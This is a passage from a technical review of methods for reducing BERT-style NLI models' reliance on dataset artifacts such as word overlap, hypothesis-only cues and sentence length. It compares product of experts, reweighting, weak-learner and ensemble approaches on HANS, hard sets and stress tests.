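| MNLI hard set | Debiased focal loss | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
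| HANS | Product of experts | 61.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| HANS | Debiased focal loss | 61.9 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

The joint product gained 1.1 points on the hard set and 6.2 on HANS, and joint focal loss gained 0.8 and 7.2. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs hardly changed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected joint treatment to work slightly worse than separate treatment, because training has to favour examples that suit both purposes. On the hard set, joint treatment did score about half a point lower.

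On HANS, the joint product of experts scored 1.7 points higher than the product trained against overlap alone. The standard deviations across runs were 1.2 and 0.6 points, so if each score averages four runs, the difference is more than twice its standard error. The gain is surprising because training against hypothesis-only cues alone had lowered the HANS score by 1.5 points. The hypothesis-only expert may have removed some cues that crowd workers tend to produce together with overlap, or it may simply have made BERT less inclined to answer "entailment", and overall accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

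The gains on the hard set are small, but the joint models' scores on it varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 points for product of experts and 0.4 for focal loss. These results are the best evidence that one training run can reduce reliance on two named artifacts. They cover only those two, each with its own expert and its own test.

### Three artifacts

Liu and colleagues added sentence length to overlap and hypothesis-only cues. They ran all three of their combinations on the same seven challenge tests as the single treatments:

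| Test | Untreated | Multiplied weights | Multiplied experts | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
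| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Both joint training methods scored below untreated BERT on HANS, on the SNLI hard set and on the surface patterns, although they had an expert for each of those artifacts. Multiplying the experts also lowered the score by 2.3 points on ordinary MNLI pairs and by an average of 2.1 points across four NLI datasets that target no particular artifact. The ensemble matched or beat the baseline on every test except the one for misleading words, where it scored half a point lower, a difference of about three pairs.

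The length expert seems the most likely cause of the losses on HANS. Liu and colleagues trained eight models with a debiasing loss, two against each of the three artifacts separately and two against all three together. The four that involved the length expert scored between 54.6% and 61.5% on HANS, all below the baseline. The other four scored between 63.8% and 71.0%, all at or above it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not use a length expert.

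But the length expert's own effect is too small to explain the results. If the changes from the three single treatments simply added up, multiplied weights would have scored 64.2% on HANS and multiplied experts 66.7%. The actual scores were 9.6 and 5.2 points lower. The first shortfall is too large to be noise, but the second could be noise, since a sum of several noisy differences may easily be off by three points. In the study by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the same sum is 64.9% for the product and 68.0% for focal loss, and both joint models scored higher. The experts must have interfered with each other in one study and not in the other. Liu and colleagues did not train on overlap and hypothesis-only cues without length, which would show most directly whether the third expert caused the shortfall.

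### Counting the same cue twice

One way for experts to interfere is to share a cue. Neither study works through this case, but an invented example with two labels shows what happens. A cue points to the correct label 80% of the time, and two experts both detect it, so each gives the label it points to a probability of 0.8. Their product is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

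The two experts together are far too confident, because the product treats one piece of evidence as two independent ones. Training still pushes the full product, which includes the main model, towards the true figure of 0.8. To bring it down from 0.94, the main model has to give the label a probability of only 0.2:

(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.128 / 0.16 = 0.8

So the main model learns the cue in reverse, and it still uses the reversed cue when the experts are removed after training. If the meaning of a pair favours one label by three to one and the cue points to the same label, the main model multiplies those odds by a quarter. The odds become three to four, and the model picks the other label.

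The hypothesis-only expert and the length expert of Liu and colleagues both have access to the length of the hypothesis. The two experts of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues probably share less information, but they still share some. One of their word-overlap features divides the number of shared words by the length of the premise, and that ratio tends to be higher for longer hypotheses.

If multiplying the experts' predictions had taught BERT to use length in reverse, its score on the length stress test should fall. That score, 79.9%, is the lowest of any treatment in the study. But it fell by 2.3 points, the same as the score on ordinary MNLI pairs, so a general loss of accuracy explains the drop equally well. Averaging the predictions would avoid the problem, since the average of two identical predictions is the same prediction.

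### Weights that shrink together

Multiplying weights has a different weakness, because it widens the gap between examples. Suppose three experts each assign the correct label a probability of 0.8. The example's weight is then 0.2³ = 0.008. If each assigns only 0.2, the weight is 0.8³ = 0.512, which is 64 times as large. With a single expert, the two weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 4 to 1.

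Liu and colleagues divide each batch's loss by the sum of its weights, so a few examples can dominate a batch. In a batch of 32 with one hard example and 31 that every cue predicts correctly, the hard one would account for 11% of the total weight with one expert and 67% with three. Mislabelled examples are likely to be among those that dominate, because no cue predicts a wrong label well. Averaging the experts avoids this problem, because with γ = 2 the ratio of a hard example's weight to an easy one's is 16 to 1, however many experts agree.

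The real experts were less extreme than these. The length expert was weak, and the overlap expert made confident predictions on only a small minority of MNLI pairs. The model trained with multiplied weights also scored 84.0% on MNLI, slightly above the baseline, which would be surprising if its training set had effectively shrunk to a small fraction of its size. Whatever went wrong affected performance on HANS much more than performance on the task as a whole.

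### One treatment undoing another

A more specific kind of interference would fit that pattern. Contradictions that crowd workers wrote by inserting "not" are evidence against the overlap rule, but the hypothesis-only expert reduces their weight.

Suppose the overlap expert gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each for two pairs. The first is a contradiction, and the hypothesis-only expert recognises it from the word "not" with a probability of 0.9. The second is an entailment, and the hypothesis-only expert gives that label 0.5. In both cases it splits the rest evenly. The table shows how strongly each pair would affect the main model, taking a main model that still gives every label the same probability when calculating the push for multiplied experts:

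| Method | Contradiction with "not" | Entailment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap expert alone, reweighting | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Multiplied weights | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Multiplied experts | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Averaged experts, γ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

With the overlap expert alone, the pair that contradicts the overlap rule counts 4.5 times as much as the one that supports it. Multiplying the weights removes this advantage, while the other two combinations keep a good part of it. This order matches the results on HANS, where multiplied weights did worst by a wide margin. However, one result from Liu and colleagues' study is evidence against this explanation. Hypothesis-only reweighting alone should also reduce the weight of such contradictions, yet it raised the HANS score by 1.9 points.

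When the experts differ in strength, the stronger one is more likely to determine a pair's weight in such conflicts. The hypothesis-only expert of Liu and colleagues, a RoBERTa model, may well be overconfident. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, multiplying the weights means that the pair contributes almost nothing to the main model's training, even if the overlap expert gets it badly wrong. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a small classifier for the same purpose, which leaves the overlap expert more influence.

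### Combining finished models

The ensemble avoids these conflicts because no expert affects another's training. It scores 72.5% on HANS, compared with 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9% for its three members. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining finished models works better than combining experts within the loss.

The comparison is uneven because the ensemble runs three BERT models on every test pair, while each of its competitors runs one. Averaging several models often improves accuracy even without debiasing, and the study has no ensemble of three ordinary BERT models to show how much of the gain comes from averaging. The closest control is a separate experiment with large RoBERTa models trained on four NLI datasets. A single model scored 79.6% on HANS, an ensemble of three scored 77.5%, and an ensemble of three different architectures scored 80.1%. Ordinary ensembling therefore does not reliably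 help on HANS, which makes it more plausible that debiasing contributed to the 72.5%, although a stronger model with more training data may behave differently from BERT.

It is also unclear why the ensemble beats its best member by so much. BERT models usually get most non-entailed HANS pairs wrong, so a majority vote among them would tend to add errors. The result makes more sense if Liu and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities and the model treated for overlap was confident where the other two were unsure. They do not describe how they combined the predictions or give separate scores for the two halves of HANS.

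*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar idea into one network instead of three. Several small classifiers share a single BERT encoder, and a router weights them for each input. A training penalty encourages the router to send different inputs to different classifiers, in the hope that each will rely on different features. At test time, the method combines their predictions pessimistically, to limit the damage if some of those features no longer predict the label. Honda and colleagues do not try to remove any shortcut, and they tune the method on ordinary data only. They also do not assign an artifact to each classifier, so the method lacks the control that named experts provide.

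### Later attempts to treat several artifacts

Other researchers have since targeted several artifacts at once, mostly without naming them. The four methods below all do this, either by using a weak model's predictions to identify examples that are too easy or by changing how the main model learns in general.

In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) generate new training pairs, as Wu and colleagues had done, but without a list of features to avoid. They train a shallow model on 2,000 MNLI pairs and use the probability it assigns to the correct label to measure how biased each pair is. They sort all pairs into five groups by bias and mark each pair with its group. They then train GPT-2 to write a pair for a given label and group, and use it to generate pairs for the less biased groups. After five rounds, the training set has grown from 393,000 pairs to about a million.

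Requesting only the least biased group created a new artifact. The generator kept producing pairs in which one sentence negates the other with "not", because the shallow model consistently rated this pattern as unbiased. Wang and colleagues therefore choose at random between low-bias groups and update the shallow model in every round. Without these two changes, accuracy on HANS was 67.8% instead of 71.7%.

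They tested BERT on the suite of Liu and colleagues. The untreated scores they compare against are identical to those of Wu and colleagues on all seven tests, so the table also lists Liu and colleagues' own baseline:

| Test | Untreated, as in *IBADR* | Untreated, Liu and colleagues | IBADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 70.3 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Surface patterns | 73.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| HANS | 53.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 |
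| Misleading words | 64.8 | 65.4 | 68.8 |
| Word relations | 85.5 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Swapped sentences | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Stress tests | 69.2 | 63.5 | 71.9 |

IBADR beats its own baseline on every test, but its gains on the SNLI hard set and the swapped sentences disappear against the other baseline. The gain on HANS is 18 points in this comparison, but about ten measured against the 61.2% that untreated BERT scores elsewhere in the same paper. Even the smaller gain is well beyond the usual noise, and the gains on the misleading words and word relations hold against both baselines.

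Much of the benefit on HANS came from a small part of the new data. Adding 10,000 generated pairs raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.1%, and another 590,000 brought it to 71.7%. Combining the full data with the product of experts gave 73.8%. It also raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.8% on the Scramble Test, which checks whether a model trained on SNLI notices word order. The average gain over the seven tests was smaller for stronger models: 2.1 points for BERT-large, 1.5 for RoBERTa-base and 0.7 for RoBERTa-large.

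Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, also use several experts, but assign one to each label. Each expert is a small classifier that separates its label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) from the other two. They reason that labels have different artifacts, overlap for entailment and negation for contradiction, and that a classifier choosing among all three labels learns these cues more slowly. To make each expert more biased, they give more weight to examples of its label that a weak model finds easy and to examples of other labels that the weak model finds hard. A softmax turns the three outputs into a single distribution before it enters an ordinary product of experts, so the experts do not multiply each other's confidence.

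BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 72.6% on HANS and fell from 84.5% to 82.7% on MNLI. On the entailed half of HANS, accuracy fell by about six points on average, with the largest drop on the lexical-overlap pairs, from 99.5% to 88.4%, and drops of 2.6 and 3.9 points on the pairs for the other two rules. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 83.7%. Jeon and colleagues trained separate models for two other tasks. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.1% on FEVER Symmetric, a fact-checking test where the claim alone does not reveal the label, and from 33.5% to 58.1% on PAWS, a paraphrase test with high word overlap. Because each task had its own model and one challenge set, these results do not show that a single model stopped relying on two artifacts. No test measured how the model's reliance on hypothesis-only cues in MNLI changed.

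*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It trains one BERT model to be less overconfident, then trains a second to imitate the first while random parts of the second model's attention are masked, so that it cannot concentrate on a few words. The paper's full title refers to mitigating multiple shortcuts, but the NLI model was tested on only one challenge set, HANS, where its score rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. On PAWS, a separate model gained 31 points on pairs that are not paraphrases and lost 15 on pairs that are. Zhao and colleagues tested a model against several shortcuts only with images. They gave each class of picture its own watermark, then tested the classifier with misleading backgrounds, misleading watermarks and both. Accuracy rose by 3.1, 6.8 and 4.5 points respectively.

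Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, did test one NLI model on two kinds of challenge set. A small BERT sorts the training pairs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Whenever the main model sees a pair of the first kind, the method mixes its representation with that of a random pair of the second kind that has the same label:

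z = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′)

Here f(x) is the representation of the easy pair, f(x′) is the representation of the hard pair, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Because the cue is weaker in the mixture, the main model has to find something both pairs share.

Average accuracy over five runs rose from 62.4% to 75.6% on MNLI's out-of-distribution test, apparently HANS, and from 62.9% to 66.5% on the stress tests. Both gains are clear, since the standard deviations on these tests were about one point. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 84.6%, compared with 84.9% without debiasing.

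Korakakis and colleagues ran nine other methods in the same setup, including the product of experts and confidence regularisation. All nine raised accuracy on the first test by between 7.3 and 10.1 points, but their effects on the stress tests ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.2. A large gain on the first test was therefore almost no indication of how a method would do on the stress tests, and researchers who used only the first test would have judged all ten methods successful.

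## Methods that do not need the artifact to be named

Joint debiasing still requires someone to find each artifact and build a bias-only model for it. Researchers with a new dataset may not know its artifacts. They can instead replace the bias-only model with one that is weak by design because it is small, is trained on little data or ignores word order. This assumes that a weak model learns artifacts before it learns much about inference, so the examples it gets right with confidence are the ones an artifact can solve. They can then train the main model as before.

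A single weak model can pick up several artifacts. Because it makes only one prediction per example, it doesn't count the same cue twice, which can happen when the predictions of several experts are multiplied. But it may miss some artifacts, or learn part of the real task and mark useful examples as biased.

### Self-debiasing with a shallow model

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first checked how early BERT learns an easy cue. They put a number before the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number encoded the correct label in a fixed share of these pairs and a wrong label in the rest. They then trained BERT as usual.

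Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT was right on nearly 100% of test pairs with a correct number and on almost none with a wrong one. By the end of training it had partly recovered (accuracy in percent):

| Share of numbers that were correct in training | Test pairs without numbers | Test pairs with correct numbers | Test pairs with wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 78.5 |
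| 0.7 | 83.9 | 92.8 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 70.4 |
| 0.9 | 83.6 | 97.1 | 61.7 |

Accuracy on examples without numbers hardly changes, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The result supports the assumption for one very easy cue, but it comes from BERT without debiasing, so it does not show that the method removes the cue.

Self-debiasing has three steps:

1. Train a copy of BERT on 2,000 random MNLI pairs for three epochs. This is the shallow model.
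2. Run it on the rest of the training set and record its probabilities.
3. Train a new BERT on the full task, using these probabilities in place of a bias-only model's in reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularisation.

Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and number of epochs without using any challenge set. They wanted a shallow model that is right on 60 to 70% of the training pairs it has not seen and gives more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. When they trained a model for one epoch on 5,000 pairs, its probabilities were too low, mostly around 0.4. The shallow model is thus deliberately overconfident, although Xiong and colleagues found that inaccurate probabilities can harm debiasing.

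Because the shallow model probably captures several artifacts, it reduces the influence of more examples than a named bias-only model would. To recover some of them, Utama and colleagues weaken the treatment during training, which they call annealing. They raise each probability b(k) to a power α and rescale:

b′(k) = b(k)^α / Σⱼ b(j)^α

The power falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 during training. If the shallow model gives the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each, the 0.90 becomes 0.83 by the end of training, and the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.17. A final power of zero would make the probabilities uniform, so the last steps would be ordinary training. In a test on paraphrases, this brought the challenge score back to the untreated level. BERT can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training, even after earlier steps have discouraged it.

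### Comparison with treatments for a named artifact

The main test of self-debiasing is whether it helps as much on a known artifact as a method built for that artifact. On HANS, where untreated BERT scored 61.5%, it did (accuracy in percent):

| Method | Named overlap cue | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
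| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

The differences go in both directions and are small for HANS. The scores for the named cue also come from earlier papers, so they have different baselines. The loss of accuracy was larger on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the product of experts with the shallow model scored 80.7%, about two points below the named version and four below untreated BERT. Annealing recovered 1.2 points. Confidence regularisation lost only 0.6 points even without annealing.

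The paraphrase results show the same tradeoff more clearly. On PAWS, the product of experts with the shallow model raised F1 for non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.4, while the version that targets overlap raised it to 61.2. But F1 for duplicates fell from 48.7 to 44.1 with the shallow model and rose slightly, to 50.3, with the overlap version. On ordinary Quora pairs, F1 for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4 with the shallow model and to 84.3 with the overlap version. The shallow model had the stronger effect, and part of that effect was to make BERT answer "duplicate" less often.

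Utama and colleagues also ran the MNLI models with confidence regularisation on four other NLI datasets, without tuning for them. The model debiased against overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two datasets and lost 0.5 and 0.6 on the other two. The self-debiased model gained 0.4 to 3.0 points on all four. They conclude that treating several artifacts at once generalises better than treating one. The results are consistent with this, but most of the differences are a point or less, and none of the four datasets isolates an artifact.

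Utama and colleagues tested the debiased models on only one NLI challenge set, HANS. To check which artifacts the shallow model learns, they trained ten shallow models and split the MNLI development set using two simple classifiers, one based on overlap features and one based on the hypothesis alone. The shallow models scored 79–85% on pairs the overlap classifier got right and 56–59% on the rest. They scored 72–77% on pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 48–50% on the rest. The shallow model therefore seems to use both kinds of cue, but these results don't show whether the final BERT relied less on hypothesis-only cues.

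### Small models as weak learners

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limit the weak model's size instead of its data. They train TinyBERT (about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million) on all of MNLI and use it in a product of experts. They also try adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to keep some of what the weak model has learned.

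To see what TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. It had answered "contradiction" on 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It had answered "entailment" on 51%, and most of those had high overlap, defined as five or more words shared between the premise and hypothesis. This is good evidence that the two known artifacts cause many of its confident errors, although long sentences can easily share five words. Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to "contradiction".

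They tested the main models on both artifacts. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs for the MNLI models. The last column comes from models trained on SNLI.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI hard set, training genres | MNLI hard set, new genres | SNLI hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
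| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Product and ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 82.0 |

Overall accuracy on HANS rose by 6.3 points with the product of experts alone and by 5.5 points with the added loss. Some of this gain came from answering "entailment" less often, but the 2019 product of experts that targeted overlap by name has the same problem. It scored 71.2% on the non-entailed half and only 64.7% on the entailed half.

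Against hypothesis-only cues, training with the product alone lowered scores on all three hard sets. With the ordinary loss added, two scores rose by less than a point and one fell slightly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose method names the artifact, had gained 1.7 points on their MNLI hard set and 1.6 on SNLI's. The weak model, TinyBERT, clearly depends on hypothesis-only cues, since it scores 66.9% on MNLI but only 46.7% on the hard set, so a failure to detect them does not explain the poor results.

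The product may have made BERT rely less on these cues while also making it worse at the task. BERT's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on ordinary MNLI pairs but by only 0.4 on the hard set from the same genres. A smaller gap between the two scores is of little use if neither improves.

Naming the artifact also gave a larger gain in fact-checking. On FEVER Symmetric, Sanh and colleagues raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% with a product of experts that did not name the artifact, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised it from 56.5% to 66.2% by targeting cues in the claim. Utama and colleagues reported almost no difference between the named and general versions on this test, but they compared the same 66.2% with an untreated score of 63.1%. They probably mixed two versions of the test, since *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists untreated BERT at 55.1% on one version and 63.1% on the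 other.

The weak learner must also stay weak. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of ordinary MNLI pairs, which is below chance. If the weak learner is too capable, it classifies most of the training set correctly. The main model then learns mainly from the weak learner's errors and ends up avoiding its correct answers too.

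### Training the weak and strong models together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, ran into this problem when they trained their lower-capacity model first and froze it. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They therefore train both models together with the loss

loss = L(product of both models) + 0.2 × L(lower-capacity model)

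Here L is the ordinary prediction loss. The second term pushes the lower-capacity model to learn whatever it can, so it should pick up the simple patterns. Only the larger model can represent the complex ones, and it is used alone to make predictions at test time.

The method is also meant to keep the two models from learning the same pattern. For every training batch, it refits the last layer of each model to predict the label as well as possible on its own. If both models contain the same cue, both use it, and the product of their predictions counts it twice. This raises the loss, so training should remove the cue from one of them. Such double counting can harm a main model trained with several named experts, but here it helps separate the two models.

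For MNLI, the lower-capacity model was a version of Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order. The scores are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs except for the last row, which comes from the 2019 paper:

| Treatment | MNLI hard set | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 61.0 | 84.3 |
| Mixed-capacity ensemble | 77.6 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| Named hypothesis-only cues | 79.8 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
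| Named overlap cue | not tested | 67.9 | not given |

This is the most direct comparison between general treatment and treatment for a named artifact, because the same general model was evaluated on both tests. On each test, it gained about half as much as the treatment built for that artifact. But the hypothesis-only treatment lowered the score on ordinary pairs by more than seven points, while the ensemble lowered it by one. Without the refitting step, the ensemble scored 77.2% and 64.3%, so joint training accounts for nearly all of the gain.

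Choosing the weak model still takes some knowledge of the artifacts. A model without word order suits these two tests because both artifacts can be detected from words alone. Clark and colleagues could not get positive results on MNLI when they used lower layers of BERT as the weak model. They also tuned the method on development sets built like the challenge sets, although one setting worked for all their tasks and they did no tuning on HANS.

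### A bag-of-words model and two lexical artifacts

In Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, the weak model is likewise a bag of words. The main model is a recurrent network older than BERT that encodes each sentence separately. Instead of multiplying predictions, the method removes from the combined output whatever the bag of words could have produced. If F is a matrix of the two models' joint outputs for a batch and G is the matrix of outputs from the bag of words alone, training uses

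F′ = (I − G(GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ) F

where I is the identity matrix. The subtracted part is the best linear reconstruction of F from G, so what remains is uncorrelated with the bag of words in this geometric sense. The main model has to supply something else to reduce the loss.

Zhou and Bansal tested one artifact linked to words such as "not", "never" and "anything", and the overlap artifact. For each, they built a balanced test from real MNLI pairs and also used a stress test. They report accuracy on the whole test and on the part where the cue misleads, averaged over five runs:

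| Test | Untreated, all | Treated, all | Untreated, misleading part | Treated, misleading part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words, balanced | 70.5 | 72.6 | 45.7 | 56.3 |
| Contradiction words, stress test | 50.9 | 54.9 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Overlap, balanced | 76.3 | 75.1 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Overlap, stress test | 58.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 46.6 |

The treatment raised accuracy on the misleading part of all four tests and lowered it by 1.4 points on ordinary MNLI. On the balanced overlap test, however, accuracy rose ten points on non-entailed pairs and fell about twelve points on entailed ones. Fewer "entailment" answers would explain much of that change, but not the higher accuracy on the misleading part of the overlap stress test, which consists of entailed pairs with added words. That gain is uncertain, because the untreated runs had a standard deviation of almost ten points.

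A second method in the same paper shows that a general treatment can help with one artifact and make another worse. It trains the word vectors so that a small classifier cannot predict the label from any single vector. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 49.5% on the misleading contradiction-word pairs, but on the misleading overlap pairs it fell from 58.5% to 56.2% in the balanced test and from 40.2% to 35.6% in the stress test. Zhou and Bansal point out that the overlap artifact depends on how the model compares the sentences, so changing individual word vectors cannot remove it.

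### Masking influential words and mixing representations

Li and colleagues' divergence-based regularisation acts on individual words of each training pair. It first scores how much each word contributes to a trained model's answer and marks the highest-scoring ones as possible shortcuts. A second model then tries to predict the label from those words alone. The more decisive its prediction, the more likely the method is to mask them in that round of training. The main model minimises

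loss = L(original pair) + λ × D(prediction on original, prediction on masked)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and λ sets its weight. The second term penalises a prediction that changes when the marked words disappear.

An influential word may be essential. If "not" is what makes a hypothesis contradict its premise, the model should change its answer when the word is masked. Because of this risk, Li and colleagues mask at random according to the second model's prediction. On HANS, this version scored 68.6%, compared with 67.4% for masking every time and 62.4% for untreated BERT. On the MNLI hard set, the scores were 78.8%, 78.0% and 77.0%, in the same order. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 84.5%.

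Interpolated learning, which mixes the representations of an easy pair and a harder pair with the same label, also raised both of its NLI challenge scores. Korakakis and colleagues found similar gains on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 68.7% on the out-of-distribution test for fact-checking and from 33.8% to 56.9% on the out-of-distribution test for paraphrases. The stress-test scores for these tasks each rose by seven points.

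Korakakis and colleagues compared older methods, including two that they class as needing prior knowledge of the biased examples. On MNLI's out-of-distribution test, those two scored 69.7% (product of experts) and 71.9% (confidence regularisation), while the weak-learner method of Sanh and colleagues, which does not need the artifact to be named, scored 71.8%. All three scored slightly below untreated BERT on the stress tests. The weak-learner method therefore did about as well as the better of the other two on the out-of-distribution test, but gave no wider protection on the stress tests.

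### Gains on both artifacts

The table lists changes in percentage points from each study's own untreated BERT. For TinyBERT, the MNLI hard-set scores cover the training genres, while for the mixed-capacity ensemble they cover new genres. For comparison, the last two rows show results from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who treated two named artifacts jointly.

| Method | HANS | MNLI hard set | Ordinary MNLI |
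|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing, product of experts | +7.0 | not tested | −3.8 |
| Self-debiasing, confidence regularisation | +6.2 | not tested | −0.6 |
| TinyBERT, product of experts | +6.3 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| TinyBERT, product and ordinary loss | +5.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Mixed-capacity ensemble | +3.4 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Divergence-based regularisation | +6.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Two named artifacts, product of experts | +6.2 | +1.1 | about 0 |
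| Two named artifacts, debiased focal loss | +7.2 | +0.8 | about 0 |

Most of the general methods do about as well on HANS as the joint named treatment. They differ more on the hard set, where a method that improves a lot on HANS can do worse than before.

Mixed-capacity ensembles, divergence-based regularisation and interpolated learning each improved every NLI challenge score reported in their papers. For the first two, those scores were on HANS and a hard set. Li and colleagues' divergence-based regularisation also improved scores on both versions of FEVER Symmetric and on PAWS, but it reached only 41.8% on PAWS, while reweighting with a shallow model reached 57.4% in the same comparison. Their results table gives no standard deviations, so the 1.8-point gain on the hard set needs to be replicated.

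### Useful examples that look biased

The main model might properly solve a pair that a weak model also gets right. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested how often this might happen. They took the MNLI validation pairs that both an ordinary BERT and a biased model got right. They deleted one word at a time, recorded how much each deletion changed the score of the correct label, and compared the two models' lists of word effects. Two annotators judged 1,000 examples from MNLI and FEVER to set a threshold for when the models were using different evidence.

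On MNLI, BERT used different evidence from the biased model in 32% of these pairs, or nearly a fifth of all validation pairs, whether the biased model was a hypothesis-only BERT or TinyBERT. In one example with "never" in the hypothesis, the biased model relied mostly on that word, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Differences from the hypothesis-only model were most common for entailment and least common for contradiction, where BERT often used the same cues.

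Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of all such pairs wastes training data. They did not train a model with these pairs at full weight, so they did not measure the effect of the lost data. They also caution that BERT may have used a different artifact in some of the pairs. If so, giving those pairs full weight would strengthen that artifact.

The opposite error is to treat every pair the weak model gets wrong as a good counterexample. Some of these pairs are difficult for other reasons, and others are mislabelled. Sanh and colleagues found that the pairs TinyBERT gets confidently wrong tend to be among the hardest to learn throughout training, a group known to contain many labelling errors. The product of experts gives these pairs the most weight in training.

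### Artifacts that a weak model misses

A weak model can miss a simple artifact if the artifact is rare. A cue found in 200 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs would appear about once in a sample of 2,000, so the shallow model of Utama and colleagues could hardly learn it, while the main model would train on all 200 pairs in every epoch. Even the strict overlap rule covers only about 12 pairs in such a sample, so the shallow model probably learns a looser form of it. TinyBERT avoids this problem because it trains on the whole training set, but it may be too small to learn a more complex artifact.

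Clark and colleagues acknowledge that artifacts can be complex, but they expect complex ones to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. In planted-cue experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, BERT followed a second cue more often once training suppressed an easier one, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. The weak-model studies planted only one cue at a time, so they did not test whether the main model turns to another cue that it learns more slowly.

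Their challenge sets also leave out other known artifacts. None of these papers gives a separate result for sentence length or for the negative words that Sanh and colleagues noticed. Rajaee and colleagues partly tested the tendency to reject entailed pairs with low overlap, and found that the TinyBERT product of experts did little to reduce it.

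## Evidence from larger and newer language models

Better pretraining is another way to improve a model without identifying the artifacts it relies on. A model that has learned more about grammar and word meaning before training on MNLI might rely less on shortcuts. As models have improved, their scores on challenge sets for different artifacts have mostly risen together, which few debiasing methods achieved. But a higher score does not prove that a model has stopped using a cue, because a better model makes fewer errors of every kind.

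### Larger encoders without debiasing

Liu and colleagues also ran their challenge tests on larger models that they had trained on MNLI in the ordinary way. The last column of the table gives, for each test separately, the best score among their six BERT-base models debiased against a single artifact (accuracy in percent):

| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Best debiased BERT-base |
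|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 72.2 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 75.5 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 87.8 |
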